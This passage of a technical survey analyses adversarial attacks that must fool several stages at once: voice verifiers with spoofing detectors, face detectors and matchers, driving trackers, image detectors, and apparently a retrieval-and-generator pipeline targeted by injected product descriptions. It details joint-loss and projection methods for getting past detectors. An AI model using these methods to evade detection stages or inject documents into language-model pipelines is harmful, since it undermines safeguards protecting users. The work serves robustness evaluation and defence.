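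The rule was meant to reduce false positives. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the two detectors wrongly flagged 3.8% and 5.1% of normal images on their own, but only 0.2% together. However, an attack now only has to fool one detector to get through. The table shows how this affects detection of weak attacks, which change each pixel by about two of its 256 brightness levels. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its figures.

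| MNIST | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Flag if both agree | Flag if either does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images flagged | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.002 | 0.087 |
| Weak attacks flagged | 0.167 | 0.113 | at most 0.113 | at least 0.167 |

Koo and colleagues don't consider weak attacks a serious problem for MNIST, because they rarely fool the digit classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, weak attacks fooled the classifier more than 85% of the time. With both detectors in place, about 40% of attempts still got through and caused an error, a rate the researchers call unacceptably high. They recommend adding another defence that works against small alterations.

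The false positive rates also provide a test of independence. On MNIST the product is 0.038 × 0.051 = 0.0019, which agrees with the measured joint rate of 0.002. On ImageNet, the same two designs separately flagged about 18% and 19% of normal images, which would give a joint rate of about 3.5% if they were independent. They clearly weren't, because both flagged the same 8.8%. Presumably some photographs change a lot under any kind of rounding, and both detectors find those suspicious. Rates that multiply on one dataset therefore may not multiply on another.

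### Attackers choose their inputs

Every average so far has been over a fixed set of inputs. This is appropriate for normal photographs, which don't change in response to the detector, but an attacker can stop using the inputs that fail.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks, because the system's owner doesn't know what the attackers will do next. But they note that intruders who discover a hole may then exploit it intensively, and that the mix of attacks is "under the control of attackers". In the formulas above, E is therefore an average over a distribution that the attacker chooses.

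In the invented example, a seller who learns that echoes work best would stop writing pitches. End-to-end success would rise from 41% to 81% for the generator that prefers echoes, and from 25% to 45% for the one that treats both alike. For the generator that prefers pitches, it would stay at 9%, since both kinds of description succeed equally rarely. The 9% covers only the two kinds of description in the test, so it may overstate how strong the defence is. A joint attack searches for a text that passes the retriever as often as an echo and the generator as often as a pitch. Such a text would succeed 81% of the time here too. The negative covariance shows that nobody wrote one for the test, but one could still exist.

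An average over fixed attacks is therefore, if anything, a lower limit on what an adaptive attacker can achieve rather than an upper one, because the best attack in the set does at least as well as the average and better ones may exist outside it. How close a real seller gets to the best attack depends on what they can find out. A seller who never sees the shop's recommendations can't tell which descriptions work and may do no better than the average, or worse.

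To put an upper limit on end-to-end success, we would need to know the highest pass rate any possible input could achieve at one of the stages. If no description had more than a 5% chance of getting past the reranker, end-to-end success could not exceed 5%, however well the attacker did against the retriever and the generator. It is much easier to show that a hundred existing attacks pass the reranker 5% of the time on average, but that doesn't establish the limit.

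## Face, voice and driving systems in which several stages must be fooled

In some attacks on voice authentication, face recognition and driving systems, the attacker, like the seller, has to get one altered input past several models. In most of these experiments, an attack optimised against one stage failed at another, but one optimised against all the stages together usually got through if the attacker had a good model of each. Both findings have exceptions, and some of the highest success rates were measured on only part of the system.

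### Four checks on a cloned voice

Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, consider a bank that has customers speak a random phrase to confirm a transaction. An attacker clones a customer's voice, which takes about 15 minutes of recorded speech, and then slightly alters the cloned recording. The altered recording x succeeds only if

V(x) = 1 and D(x) = 1 and T(x) = 1 and L(x) = 1.

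V is the speaker verifier and D is the spoofing detector, which looks for synthetic speech. T is a transcription program that checks the wording, and L is a person who may listen to the recording later if the transaction seems suspicious or the customer disputes it.

Unaltered cloned speech often passed the verifier but rarely passed the spoofing detector as well. Kassis and Hengartner used 20,000 fakes from ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of real and synthetic speech. The verifier alone accepted 71.65% of them. The verifier and a spoofing detector together accepted between 1.45% and 3.9%, depending on which of three detectors was used.

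We can use these figures to roughly test whether the two stages are independent, as Kinnunen and colleagues assumed in their tandem cost model. One detector, lcnnHalf, accepted 8.06% of the unaltered fakes, and the verifier accepted 71.65%. If the stages were independent, the pair would have accepted about 5.8%, but it accepted only 3.9%. Assuming independence also gives too high a rate for the other two detectors. If the paper used the same recordings for all these measurements, fakes that passed a detector were less likely than average to pass the verifier. However, nobody had optimised these fakes to pass both stages.

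### Alterations that don't survive as sound

Two earlier attacks on spoofing detectors had high reported success rates, but Kassis and Hengartner give two main reasons why they would fail against a real bank. First, the attacks were designed without considering the verifier, and removing traces of synthesis may also remove what makes the voice sound like the customer's. Second, the attacks altered a spectrogram instead of the sound itself.

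A spectrogram records how strong each frequency is at each moment. Voice systems compute it from the sound and discard the phase, which describes how far each wave is through its cycle. An attacker who alters a spectrogram has to turn it back into sound, because the bank accepts only sound. Earlier attackers combined the altered strengths with the phase of the original recording. No human voice would produce that mismatch, and a spoofing detector may pick it up. A neural network could generate the sound instead, but this leaves new traces of synthesis.

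Kassis and Hengartner measured how much of the attack this conversion destroys, using detectors to which the attacker had full access. With fairly large alterations, one detector accepted every altered spectrogram it received directly, but only 59% after conversion to sound and back. For a second detector, lcnnHalf, the rate fell from 100% to 50%, and with alterations twice as large it fell from 100% to 2%. A third detector still accepted nearly all the converted recordings. But when the researchers tried these attacks on detectors the attacker couldn't inspect, the success rate was never more than 2.5 percentage points above the rate for unaltered fakes. The attacks failed even though these tests didn't include a verifier as a second stage.

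The solution was to alter the sound directly. Let g be the calculation that turns a sound x into a spectrogram, and ℓ the attacker's loss, a number that gets lower as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. By the chain rule,

∂ℓ/∂x = ∂ℓ/∂g × ∂g/∂x.

The usual software for g couldn't compute the last factor, so Kassis and Hengartner rewrote that software. The attacker can then calculate how each small change to the sound affects the loss, without having to convert a spectrogram back into sound.

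### The joint loss

To deal with the verifier, Kassis and Hengartner minimise a weighted sum,

λ₁ × verifier loss(x, y) + λ₂ × detector loss(x),

while changing no point of the sound wave by more than a small amount ε. Here y is a real recording of the customer. The verifier loss is low if x and y seem to come from the same speaker, and the detector loss is low if x seems to come from a human. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each counts.

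A low sum of the two losses doesn't guarantee that both stages will accept the sound. One loss can be extremely low while the other is still too high to pass, so the attacker has to find weights that prevent this. Changes to the sound that lower one loss may also raise the other, a problem that has mattered more for detectors of adversarial images.

Kassis and Hengartner compared the joint attack with attacks on either stage alone. The attacker had no access to the target and used surrogates whose detector design and training recordings differed from the target's. The table shows the share of fakes that passed both the verifier and the detector at each method's best setting.

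| Target's detector | Unaltered | Detector-only attack | Verifier-only attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lcnnFull | 1.45% | 22.73% | 11.59% | 34.09% |
| lcnnHalf | 3.9% | 52.24% | 36.1% | 73.5% |
| SENet | 3.64% | 66.58% | 93.57% | 91.49% |

The joint attack was the most successful attack against two of the three systems, but the paper's headline figure of 93.57% comes from the attack on the verifier alone. Kassis and Hengartner suggest that making a fake more like a real recording of the customer also removes traces of synthesis, because the real recording has none. A single-stage attack can therefore pass another stage if similar changes help against both, though this one did much worse against the other two detectors.

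An attacker who couldn't test different settings might do much worse than the results in the table. Against the lcnnFull system, the joint attack reached 34.09%, but only 4.6% with the same surrogate and a larger ε, and at most 12.22% with the other surrogate.

All these rates cover only V and D. To check the wording, Kassis and Hengartner compared transcripts of 25 altered recordings that had passed both stages with transcripts of the unaltered fakes. The transcripts matched in 18 cases. In five of the other seven, people couldn't understand the fake even before the alteration. Leaving out those five, the researchers count 19 successes out of 20. In a listening test on the same 25 pairs, people who heard one version again identified it correctly 54% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing. This suggests that the alteration is hard to hear, but the test doesn't measure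 whether the fakes sound like the customer. So the paper has no success rate for all four conditions together.

Phone calls pose a problem similar to conversion, because phone software compresses the sound and some data is lost in transmission. When the researchers sent the recordings over the internet using a common compression method, the joint attack's best result was 37.2%, compared with 5.79% for unaltered fakes. The largest alterations did best in these tests, whereas smaller ones had often done better without compression. Some of these tests used a different verifier, so compression may not account for the whole drop from the earlier results.

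### Keeping the speaker's identity

Gomez-Alanis, Gonzalez-Lopez and Peinado (2022), in *Adversarial Transformation of Spoofing Attacks for Voice Biometrics*, take a slightly different approach to the verifier. A cloned voice already resembles the customer's, so they only try to preserve the resemblance while fooling the detector. They train a neural network to transform fakes, with the loss

detector loss + β × change in the speaker embedding.

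The speaker embedding is the verifier's representation of a voice. An attacker without access to the target system's parameters submits recordings, notes which ones the system accepts, and trains surrogate models on the results.

The paper measures success by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. For synthetic and converted speech, the attack raised the whole system's rate from 20.13% to 39.15%, while the best standard attack on the detector raised it to 25.44%. For replayed recordings, the attack raised the rate from 13.37% to 36.63%, compared with 26.77% for the best standard attack. The attack hardly changed the verifier's own error rate, as intended. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the joint loss, because the standard attacks also used a different search method.

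Large alterations by the standard methods backfired. In one case, they reduced the system's error rate for synthetic speech from 20.13% without an attack to 2.45%, because both stages could recognise the altered fakes more easily.

### Voice attacks since then

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) covers work up to March 2026 and also defines success as a fake exceeding both the verifier's and the detector's thresholds. Some of the later attacks it describes achieve this without a joint loss. SiFDetectCracker (2023) alters only the silences and background noise in a recording. It fooled spoofing detectors more than 80% of the time, and the verifier still accepted the recordings because the parts that identify the speaker were unchanged. A single-stage attack can therefore get past a second stage by changing only parts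 of the input that the second stage hardly uses.

SMIA (Kamel and others, 2025) is an attack that alters frequencies people can't hear. It got past combined systems 82% of the time without access to their parameters. But Kamel and colleagues warn that compression or a phone line may remove those frequencies and so weaken the attack.

In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) train the vocoder, the component of a speech synthesiser that turns a spectrogram into sound, to produce speech that spoofing detectors classify as human. The audio then needs no later alteration. Training against one detector raised that detector's equal error rate from 5.8% to 39.05%, where 50% would mean guessing. The equal error rate of AASIST, a detector not used in training, rose from 0.85% to 21.09%.

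Adding a second detector to the training raised AASIST's rate only slightly, to 23.26%. Most of the transfer therefore came from the first detector, or perhaps from changing the vocoder, since the detectors had learned to recognise the original one. Cui and colleagues kept the part of the synthesiser that represents the speaker fixed, but they didn't test whether a speaker verifier would accept the result.

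Developers can also merge the two stages into one model. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) presents one that classifies each recording as the customer, another person or a fake. Several types of adversarial attack still received scores that overlapped with those of real people, so a merged model can have the same weakness as two separate ones.

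### A face that stays detectable

In a face recognition system, a detector finds and crops the face in an image, and a matcher then compares it with registered faces. In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) digitally add patterned eyeglass frames to a photograph so that the matcher mistakes the person for someone else. Large frames leave more room for a pattern that fools the matcher, but they hide features that the detector needs.

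For one subject, the face detector's first network gave the original photographs an average detection probability of 0.83. Large frames with an unoptimised pattern reduced this to 0.54, and the system no longer found the face. The joint attack minimises

α × detection loss + matching loss,

where the detection loss penalises any fall in the detection probability, and α is its weight. With the optimised pattern, the same subject's probability rose to 0.87, higher than without any frames, and the matcher identified the person as the target.

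By comparison, attacks on either component alone always fooled that component but fooled the other less than half the time, so their overall success was below 50%.

The joint attack succeeded every time for four subjects and 67% of the time for the fifth. For the fifth, the average detection probability was 0.85 and the attack always fooled the matcher, so the failures would have to come from the face detector, although the paper's text says that every face stayed detectable. The experiment shows that one pattern can get through both stages when the attacker has full access to both components. But it had only five identities with five photographs each, which is too few to estimate how often the attack would work on other people. The researchers also didn't print the frames or test them in front of a camera.

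Anna could avoid recognition by failing any one stage. Hiding is harder in other systems Singh and colleagues describe, which raise an alarm if they find no face. To avoid both the alarm and recognition, Anna would have to pass the face detector and fail the matcher, so she too would need particular results from two stages. The joint attack achieved this for all five subjects.

Without such an alarm, fooling one small part of the system can be enough. The face detector MTCNN runs three networks in sequence. The first, P-Net, proposes regions that may contain a face, and the other two check and refine them. In *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019) attacked only P-Net because they thought it would be hard to attack all three networks at once with the usual gradient methods. MTCNN missed faces in videos much more often when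 people wore printed black-and-white patterns on a medical mask or directly on their cheeks. The attacker had full access to MTCNN, and the patterns didn't work well for people whose photographs weren't used to make them.

Singh and colleagues also optimised against P-Net alone, even for impersonation, where the other two networks must accept the face as well. Those networks usually did, presumably because the photograph contained a real face that they would have accepted anyway. A joint attack may therefore be able to leave out stages that the alteration doesn't affect.

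### When a car remembers what it saw

In a driving system, an object detector examines each video frame, and a tracker links its detections over time to estimate how each object is moving. Jia, Lu and colleagues studied how tracking affects attacks in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019, published at ICLR 2020).

The tracker starts a new track only after the object detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes a track only after R consecutive frames without a match. For video at 30 frames per second, the recommended values are H = 6 and R = 60, so a few false detections or misses don't create or delete a track. An attacker who fools only the object detector has to hide a stop sign for 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds, before the tracker deletes its track.

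Jia and colleagues convert this into a required success rate of over 98% per frame, which no attack had reached. Even 98% may not be enough. If frames were independent, an attack with a 98% success rate would have about a 30% chance of succeeding in 60 frames in a row (0.98⁶⁰), and one with a 90% success rate would have about a 0.2% chance. These figures are probably too low, because a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Still, the tracker makes hiding much harder, because an attack that targets only one stage has to succeed in many frames.

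Jia and colleagues therefore designed an attack around the tracker. For each object, the tracker predicts a position in the next frame and matches it to a nearby detection. The attack makes the object detector miss the car in front and report a similar object slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track. The tracker treats the shift as movement and updates the car's estimated velocity. When the attack stops, the predicted position has drifted too far from the real car for correct detections to match the track. The system needs six frames to start a new track, and the false one can last for another 60 because the tracker is designed to tolerate missed detections.

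The attack succeeded almost every time when it lasted three frames, while an attack that only made the object detector miss the car succeeded at most 25% of the time. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave new detections. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) likewise reports that an attack on pedestrian trackers did better than existing attacks on object detection.

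Jia and colleagues tested the attack digitally, on only 20 video clips that they selected by hand as suitable from 100 random ones. They counted an attack as successful if the tracker lost the car. With H = 6, though, the car in front would be missing for only a fifth of a second, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would cause a crash.

### From missed signs to missed stops

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding stop signs from an object detector makes a car drive through them. They printed stop signs with patterns from earlier attacks, filmed them from the road and measured how often object detectors recognised them at each distance. They then used these rates in a simulator with a tracker, a route planner and controls for steering and braking.

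The strongest attack fooled its object detector 71.2% of the time, averaged over nine distance ranges up to 45 metres, but none of the attacks made the car pass the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. In the five farthest ranges, this detector also missed an ordinary stop sign, so its misses there counted as attack successes even though the attack didn't cause them. Between 5 and 10 metres, the attack succeeded only 10% of the time.

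An attack has to work while the car still has room to brake. The simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. With another of the attacks, the object detector still recognised the altered sign in 90.4% of frames taken from 15 to 20 metres away, often enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to use the distribution of sizes at which a sign appears in the image as a car approaches. Earlier attackers had optimised equally for all sizes. But a sign of width L at distance D has an image size of s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length, so if the car's speed is constant, the sign appears at size s with a frequency proportional to 1/s². It therefore looks small in most frames and large in only a few. The redesigned attacks also cover only distances from which the car can detect the sign and still stop in time.

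With both changes, the car passed the stop line in 10% to 100% of simulated runs, up from zero, an average increase of about 70 percentage points. Each figure comes from only ten runs. The attacker had full access to the object detector but didn't need the tracker's exact settings. The redesigned version of one attack caused violations in about 98% of runs across six combinations of tracker and braking settings, compared with 18% for the original.

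Attacks on the object detector alone sometimes succeed. An older attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide pedestrians caused a collision in about 47% of simulated runs, and redesigning it raised the rate to 82%. The original pattern worked fairly well at the distances where the car needed to start braking, although it wasn't designed to.

### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used printed signs to test six versions of earlier hiding attacks on four commercial car models, driven at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They had no access to the cars' software and built the patterns on surrogates. Some cars recognised only one of the two kinds of sign used, which left 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, both hiding a stop sign from the same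 car, and the other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks built on surrogates.

Three of the four cars kept signs in memory much longer than an ordinary tracker does. After detecting a sign for one second, they stored it for at least a minute, until the car had driven past its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, while one success is enough to make the car report a sign that isn't there.

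Suppose there are m such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability x. If the moments are independent, the success rates are

- x^m for hiding a real sign
- 1 − (1 − x)^m for inserting a false one.

With x = 50% and m = 5, the attacker succeeds in hiding a sign 3% of the time and in inserting one 97% of the time. Memory can therefore make hiding a sign harder than inserting one, whereas hiding was easier for Anna and Ben.

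However, memory doesn't fully explain why the attacks on real cars failed. The car that the attacks fooled had a memory for stop signs, while the one car without such memory resisted every attack. Another likely cause is that the surrogates were poor models of the cars' software, and the experiment can't show how much each cause contributed. The assumption that each moment is independent is also doubtful, because the sticker on the sign stays the same. A pattern that fools a car's software at one moment may fool it throughout, which would fit the finding that each attack either succeeded or failed in all three runs.

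### How much the attacker has to know

Joint attacks succeeded most often when the attacker knew the system well. Singh and colleagues had full access to every component, and Jia and colleagues used the tracker's own calculations to choose where the false object should appear. Kassis and Hengartner provide the best evidence on attacks without such access. Their joint attack succeeded practically every time on the surrogates, but its best results on systems the attacker couldn't inspect ranged from 34% to 91%. Including every stage in the loss therefore helps only to the extent that the surrogates resemble the real stages.

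The knowledge an attacker needs can be quite general, though. The redesigned stop signs depended mainly on camera geometry and braking distance, which an attacker can estimate without access to a particular car's software. Similarly, the seller might need to know how retrievers generally score text and how many products get through. An edit optimised only for the generator would need some luck to get past the retriever, just as the T-shirt pattern happened to work at the right distances. It might have a better chance with the reranker, which is also a language model, just as the attack on the speaker verifier sometimes fooled the spoofing detector.

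## Detectors in front of a classifier

An image classifier with a detector in front of it is a serial filter, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong label must evade the detector and fool the classifier with the same image. Several times since 2017, researchers have reported that attacks fail against such a pair, and others have then built attacks that succeed. A failed attack can be evidence that the pipeline is robust, but sometimes it shows only that the attack was weak.

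### Where a surviving attack has to lie

Let C be the set of images to which the classifier gives the attacker's label, and D the set of images that the detector accepts. Let B be the set of images the attacker is able or willing to use, for instance those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. An attack survives only if it lies in the overlap of all three sets,

C ∩ D ∩ B.

An attack on the classifier alone searches C ∩ B, and whatever it finds is in D only by luck.

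A joint attack can fail either because the overlap is empty, in which case no attack can succeed within those limits, or because the search missed the images in it. The measured success rate is zero in both cases.

### Three ways to search

Suppose an image consists of only two numbers, u and v. Both start at 0, and the attacker can change each by at most 1.2. The classifier gives the wrong label if 3u + v is at least 4, and the detector accepts the image if 3u − v is at most 2.

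Moving in the direction (3, 1) fools the classifier fastest, and moving in the direction (−3, 1) gets past the detector fastest. The cosine of the angle between these two gradients is −0.8, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.

Subtracting the detector's condition from the classifier's gives 2v ≥ 2, so v must be at least 1. An attacker who could change each number by at most 0.9 would always fail. With a limit of 1.2, the overlap is a small triangle that contains the point (1, 1.1). So the two gradients can oppose each other strongly even when a successful attack exists.

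There are three common ways to search for it:

- A weighted sum follows both gradients at once, (3, 1) + λ(−3, 1), where λ is the weight on the detector.
- Alternating steps follow (3, 1) while the label is still right and (−3, 1) once it is wrong.
- Projection also alternates, but first removes from the chosen gradient p its component along the other gradient q, which leaves p − (p·q / q·q)q. Here the classifier step becomes (0.6, 1.8), which raises 3u + v without changing 3u − v.

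Each search in the table starts at (0, 0), moves by a tenth of its direction at every step, with u and v capped at 1.2, and stops as soon as both conditions hold.

| Search | Outcome | 3u + v (at least 4) | 3u − v (at most 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.2 | fails at (1.2, 1.2) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.6 | succeeds at step 8 | 4.08 | 1.68 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | fails at (0, 1.2) | 1.2 | −1.2 |
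| Alternating steps | fails, jumping between two points | 3.9 or 4.8 | 1.5 or 2.4 |
| Projection | succeeds at step 16 | 4.08 | 1.68 |

With λ = 1, the search uses up its allowed change satisfying the detector, which would have accepted the image anyway. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this "perturbation waste" in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The alternating search fails because each detector step undoes most of the previous classifier step, but it succeeds with steps half as long. Projection needs no weight, but here it takes twice as many steps as a weighted sum with a good weight.

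In a real network, the gradients change from point to point, so a weight that suits the start of the search may not suit the end. The gradients also conflict in practice. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared the gradient for fooling a classifier with the gradient for lowering one of their detector's two scores. Over 1,000 adversarial images, the cosine between the two gradients had a median of −0.762 and was negative for 99.8% of the images.

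### Ten detectors and their combinations

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them, though one was harder than the rest. Some were weak even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. One had recognised 99% of simple attacks, but it caught only 81% when tested on a stronger standard attack, and it flagged 28% of normal images.

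To simulate attackers who knew the detector, Carlini and Wagner often merged the detector and classifier into a single classifier with an extra label, "adversarial". They could then use an existing attack to search for an image that received any chosen label except that one. When the detector was a second neural network, this always succeeded on handwritten digits. Adding the detector raised the average distortion, the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values, only from 2.05 to 2.31.

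The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images for which the output varied too much. The merged objective did badly against it. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks, which Carlini and Wagner could have reported as a fairly good defence, but they found that the objective was badly scaled for their search method. They replaced it with one that pushed the outputs of many randomly reduced copies of the classifier towards the same wrong label, and 98% of attacks succeeded.

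They also tested Li and Li's cascade, which accepts an image only if all of its classifiers accept it. Against the stronger attack, the cascade's first stage caught 62% of altered digits and flagged 37% of normal ones. The full cascade was useless as a filter because it flagged 92% of normal digits and 98% of normal CIFAR-10 photographs.

An obvious response is to combine several weak detectors. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this with three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10, rejecting an image if any of them flagged it. Their attack always worked to lower the score of whichever detector was closest to flagging the image. It got past all three with an average distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a classifier with no detector.

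Testing the three detectors with attacks on one at a time could have made the combination seem much stronger than it was. Images built to pass one of the detectors passed the other two only 18% and 21% of the time. Images built to pass either of those two passed the first detector more than 90% of the time, but passed the remaining one only about half the time.

### Better searches against the same detectors

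Bryniarski and colleagues introduced the projection method and tested it on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the attacker's label and passed the detector. Each pixel could change by at most 1% of its range, and each detector flagged 5% of normal images.

| Detector looks at | Success in the original paper | Alternating steps | Projection |
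|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of planted weaknesses | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Activity inside the classifier | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | not tested | 98.8% |

With changes of up to 8/255 (about 3%), every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Even with the detectors set to reject half of all normal images, which would make them unusable in practice, the better attack method for each detector succeeded 62% to 98% of the time.

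The original success rates were therefore low mostly because the attacks failed to find adversarial examples that existed. Neither new method was always better. Against the second detector, alternating steps succeeded more than twice as often as projection. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly.

### Why strong detection is a surprising claim

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt very good detection results. Suppose a system with a detector labels an image x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of x. Tramèr proves that we can turn this system into a classifier with no reject option that correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

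Suppose z is an altered image within ε/2 of x. If the system labels z, that label must be right. If it rejects z, we can search the images within ε/2 of z for one it accepts. There is at least one, because x itself is that close. Any accepted image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is right too. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

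Searching all the nearby images is intractable for a neural network, so nobody could use this classifier. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector that does better than practical classifiers. But the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If that is right, a claim of excellent detection is about as surprising as a claim of excellent robust classification at half the distance.

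Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance. For systems with mathematically proven robustness, the figures were much closer, at 37% for a detector at 8/255 and 39% for a classifier at 4/255.

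*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) builds on this result to argue that a model can learn robustness from less data if it can both reject inputs and adapt to the test inputs before labelling them.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors still do much better against standard attacks than against attacks aimed at them. The detector of Yun and colleagues separated normal CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly from those made by several standard attacks. To test it against stronger attacks, they measured the share of correctly labelled images on which the attack failed, either because the label stayed correct or because the detector flagged the image. With changes of up to 8/255 and 5% of normal images flagged, this share was 33.7% under projection and 20.7% under the older method, a weighted sum with λ = 1. Under an attack that made 1,000 queries and used only the classifier's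 outputs, the share was 97.6%.

Yun and colleagues also paired the detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples. The weighted-sum attack then failed on at least 93% of the images, a much better result, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks on the detector have yet to be tried.

In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four standard types of detector directly, and 97% to 100% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also passed the detector. Their own detector is a second copy of the classifier, trained on images built to fool both copies. It flags an image if it gives too little probability to the first copy's label. It let through 51% to 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier, and flagged about 5% of normal images. Without the training on such attacks, it let through 99.8% on CIFAR-10.

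The attacks used in that training limited the change to each pixel. When attacks limited the total distortion instead, about 95% of successful attacks passed the detector on two of the three datasets, but only 38% did on the third. So a detector that is fairly robust within one set of limits B can be nearly useless within another.

### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows that a pipeline is robust only if the search was sure to find an attack whenever one exists, and the cases above show that ordinary searches aren't. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried attacks tailored to them, and no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

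Sometimes it's possible to show that an attack's search missed easy solutions in the overlap. Tramèr describes a digit detector that reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks with distortions up to 8.9. But the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit is much smaller than 8.9, so the attacker could usually have submitted an ordinary picture of another digit, which a detector shouldn't flag.

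An adaptive evaluation tries to find such solutions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. For a pipeline, the attack's objective therefore has to cover every stage that could reject the input. *USAD* (2026), which proposes a statistical detector, describes an adaptive test in which the attacker has full access to both stages and maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's score. This is a joint attack, but it uses only one fixed weighting of the two terms. In the example above, λ = 1 failed where λ = 0.6 succeeded.

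Researchers should therefore try several weights and search methods and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds. They should also check that each search works. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) gives six automatic signs that a gradient search has gone wrong. A simpler check is to relax the limits until an attack must exist, as in the digit example, and see whether the search finds one.

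Tests of a detector have to include normal inputs, because a detector that flags everything stops every attack. A detection rate therefore means little without a false positive rate. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) criticises a prominent 2018 detector because its test set contained only adversarial images, which made false positives impossible to see. Researchers should also test on more than one dataset and with more than one kind of limit, and repeat the tests when a stage changes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) point out in *GraphRectify* that a detector that uses a classifier's internal features may stop working when developers replace the classifier.

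Even a careful adaptive evaluation gives only a lower limit, as an average over fixed attacks does. Researchers need a proof to show that the overlap is empty, as in the example where v had to be at least 1, but they rarely have one for large models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

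### What extra stages can still achieve

A detector can make attacks harder even if it doesn't prevent them. In the two-number example, it raises the smallest successful distortion from 1.26 to 1.41. The detector that switched off random parts of the classifier raised the average distortion on digits from 2.05 to 3.68, which people can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it raised the distortion about fivefold, but the changes were still invisible. Requiring more distortion therefore protects a system only if the distortion then exceeds some real limit, such as the amount a person would notice.

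Extra stages can also make it harder for an attacker to experiment. An attacker who can't inspect a system often sends it many slightly different versions of one image, and some detectors look for this pattern. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents such a detector and reports that an existing adaptive attack beat it only by adding substantial noise. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would have to do the same, but one attack's failure to find a subtler solution doesn't show that none exists.

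The attacker may need to know more as well, though keeping the detector's parameters secret doesn't always help much. Carlini and Wagner trained their own version of one defended classifier on separate data, and 98% of the attacks built on it transferred to the original. Designing an adaptive attack also takes expertise, which AI may make easier to get. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents that had the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences, and the best agent had a success rate of 21%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the rate would probably be much higher now.

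How much a detector helps depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. A detector that lets through 57% of attacks, like the one in *Learning to Verify*, substantially reduces the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It helps much less against an attacker who can keep submitting new versions without being blocked, as a seller editing a product description may be able to do.

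## From rejecting attacks to selecting documents

To expect the findings about single-stage and joint attacks on voices, faces and images to hold for injected documents as well, we need an argument with five premises:

1. An injected document has no effect unless it passes every stage.
2. Some document passes every stage and still does what the attacker wants.
3. The attacker can find such a document with the access they have.
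4. Whether a stage accepts the document doesn't depend on the other documents.
5. The document reaches each stage unchanged.

The conclusion is that joint attacks on retrieval pipelines should survive, while single-stage attacks often should not.

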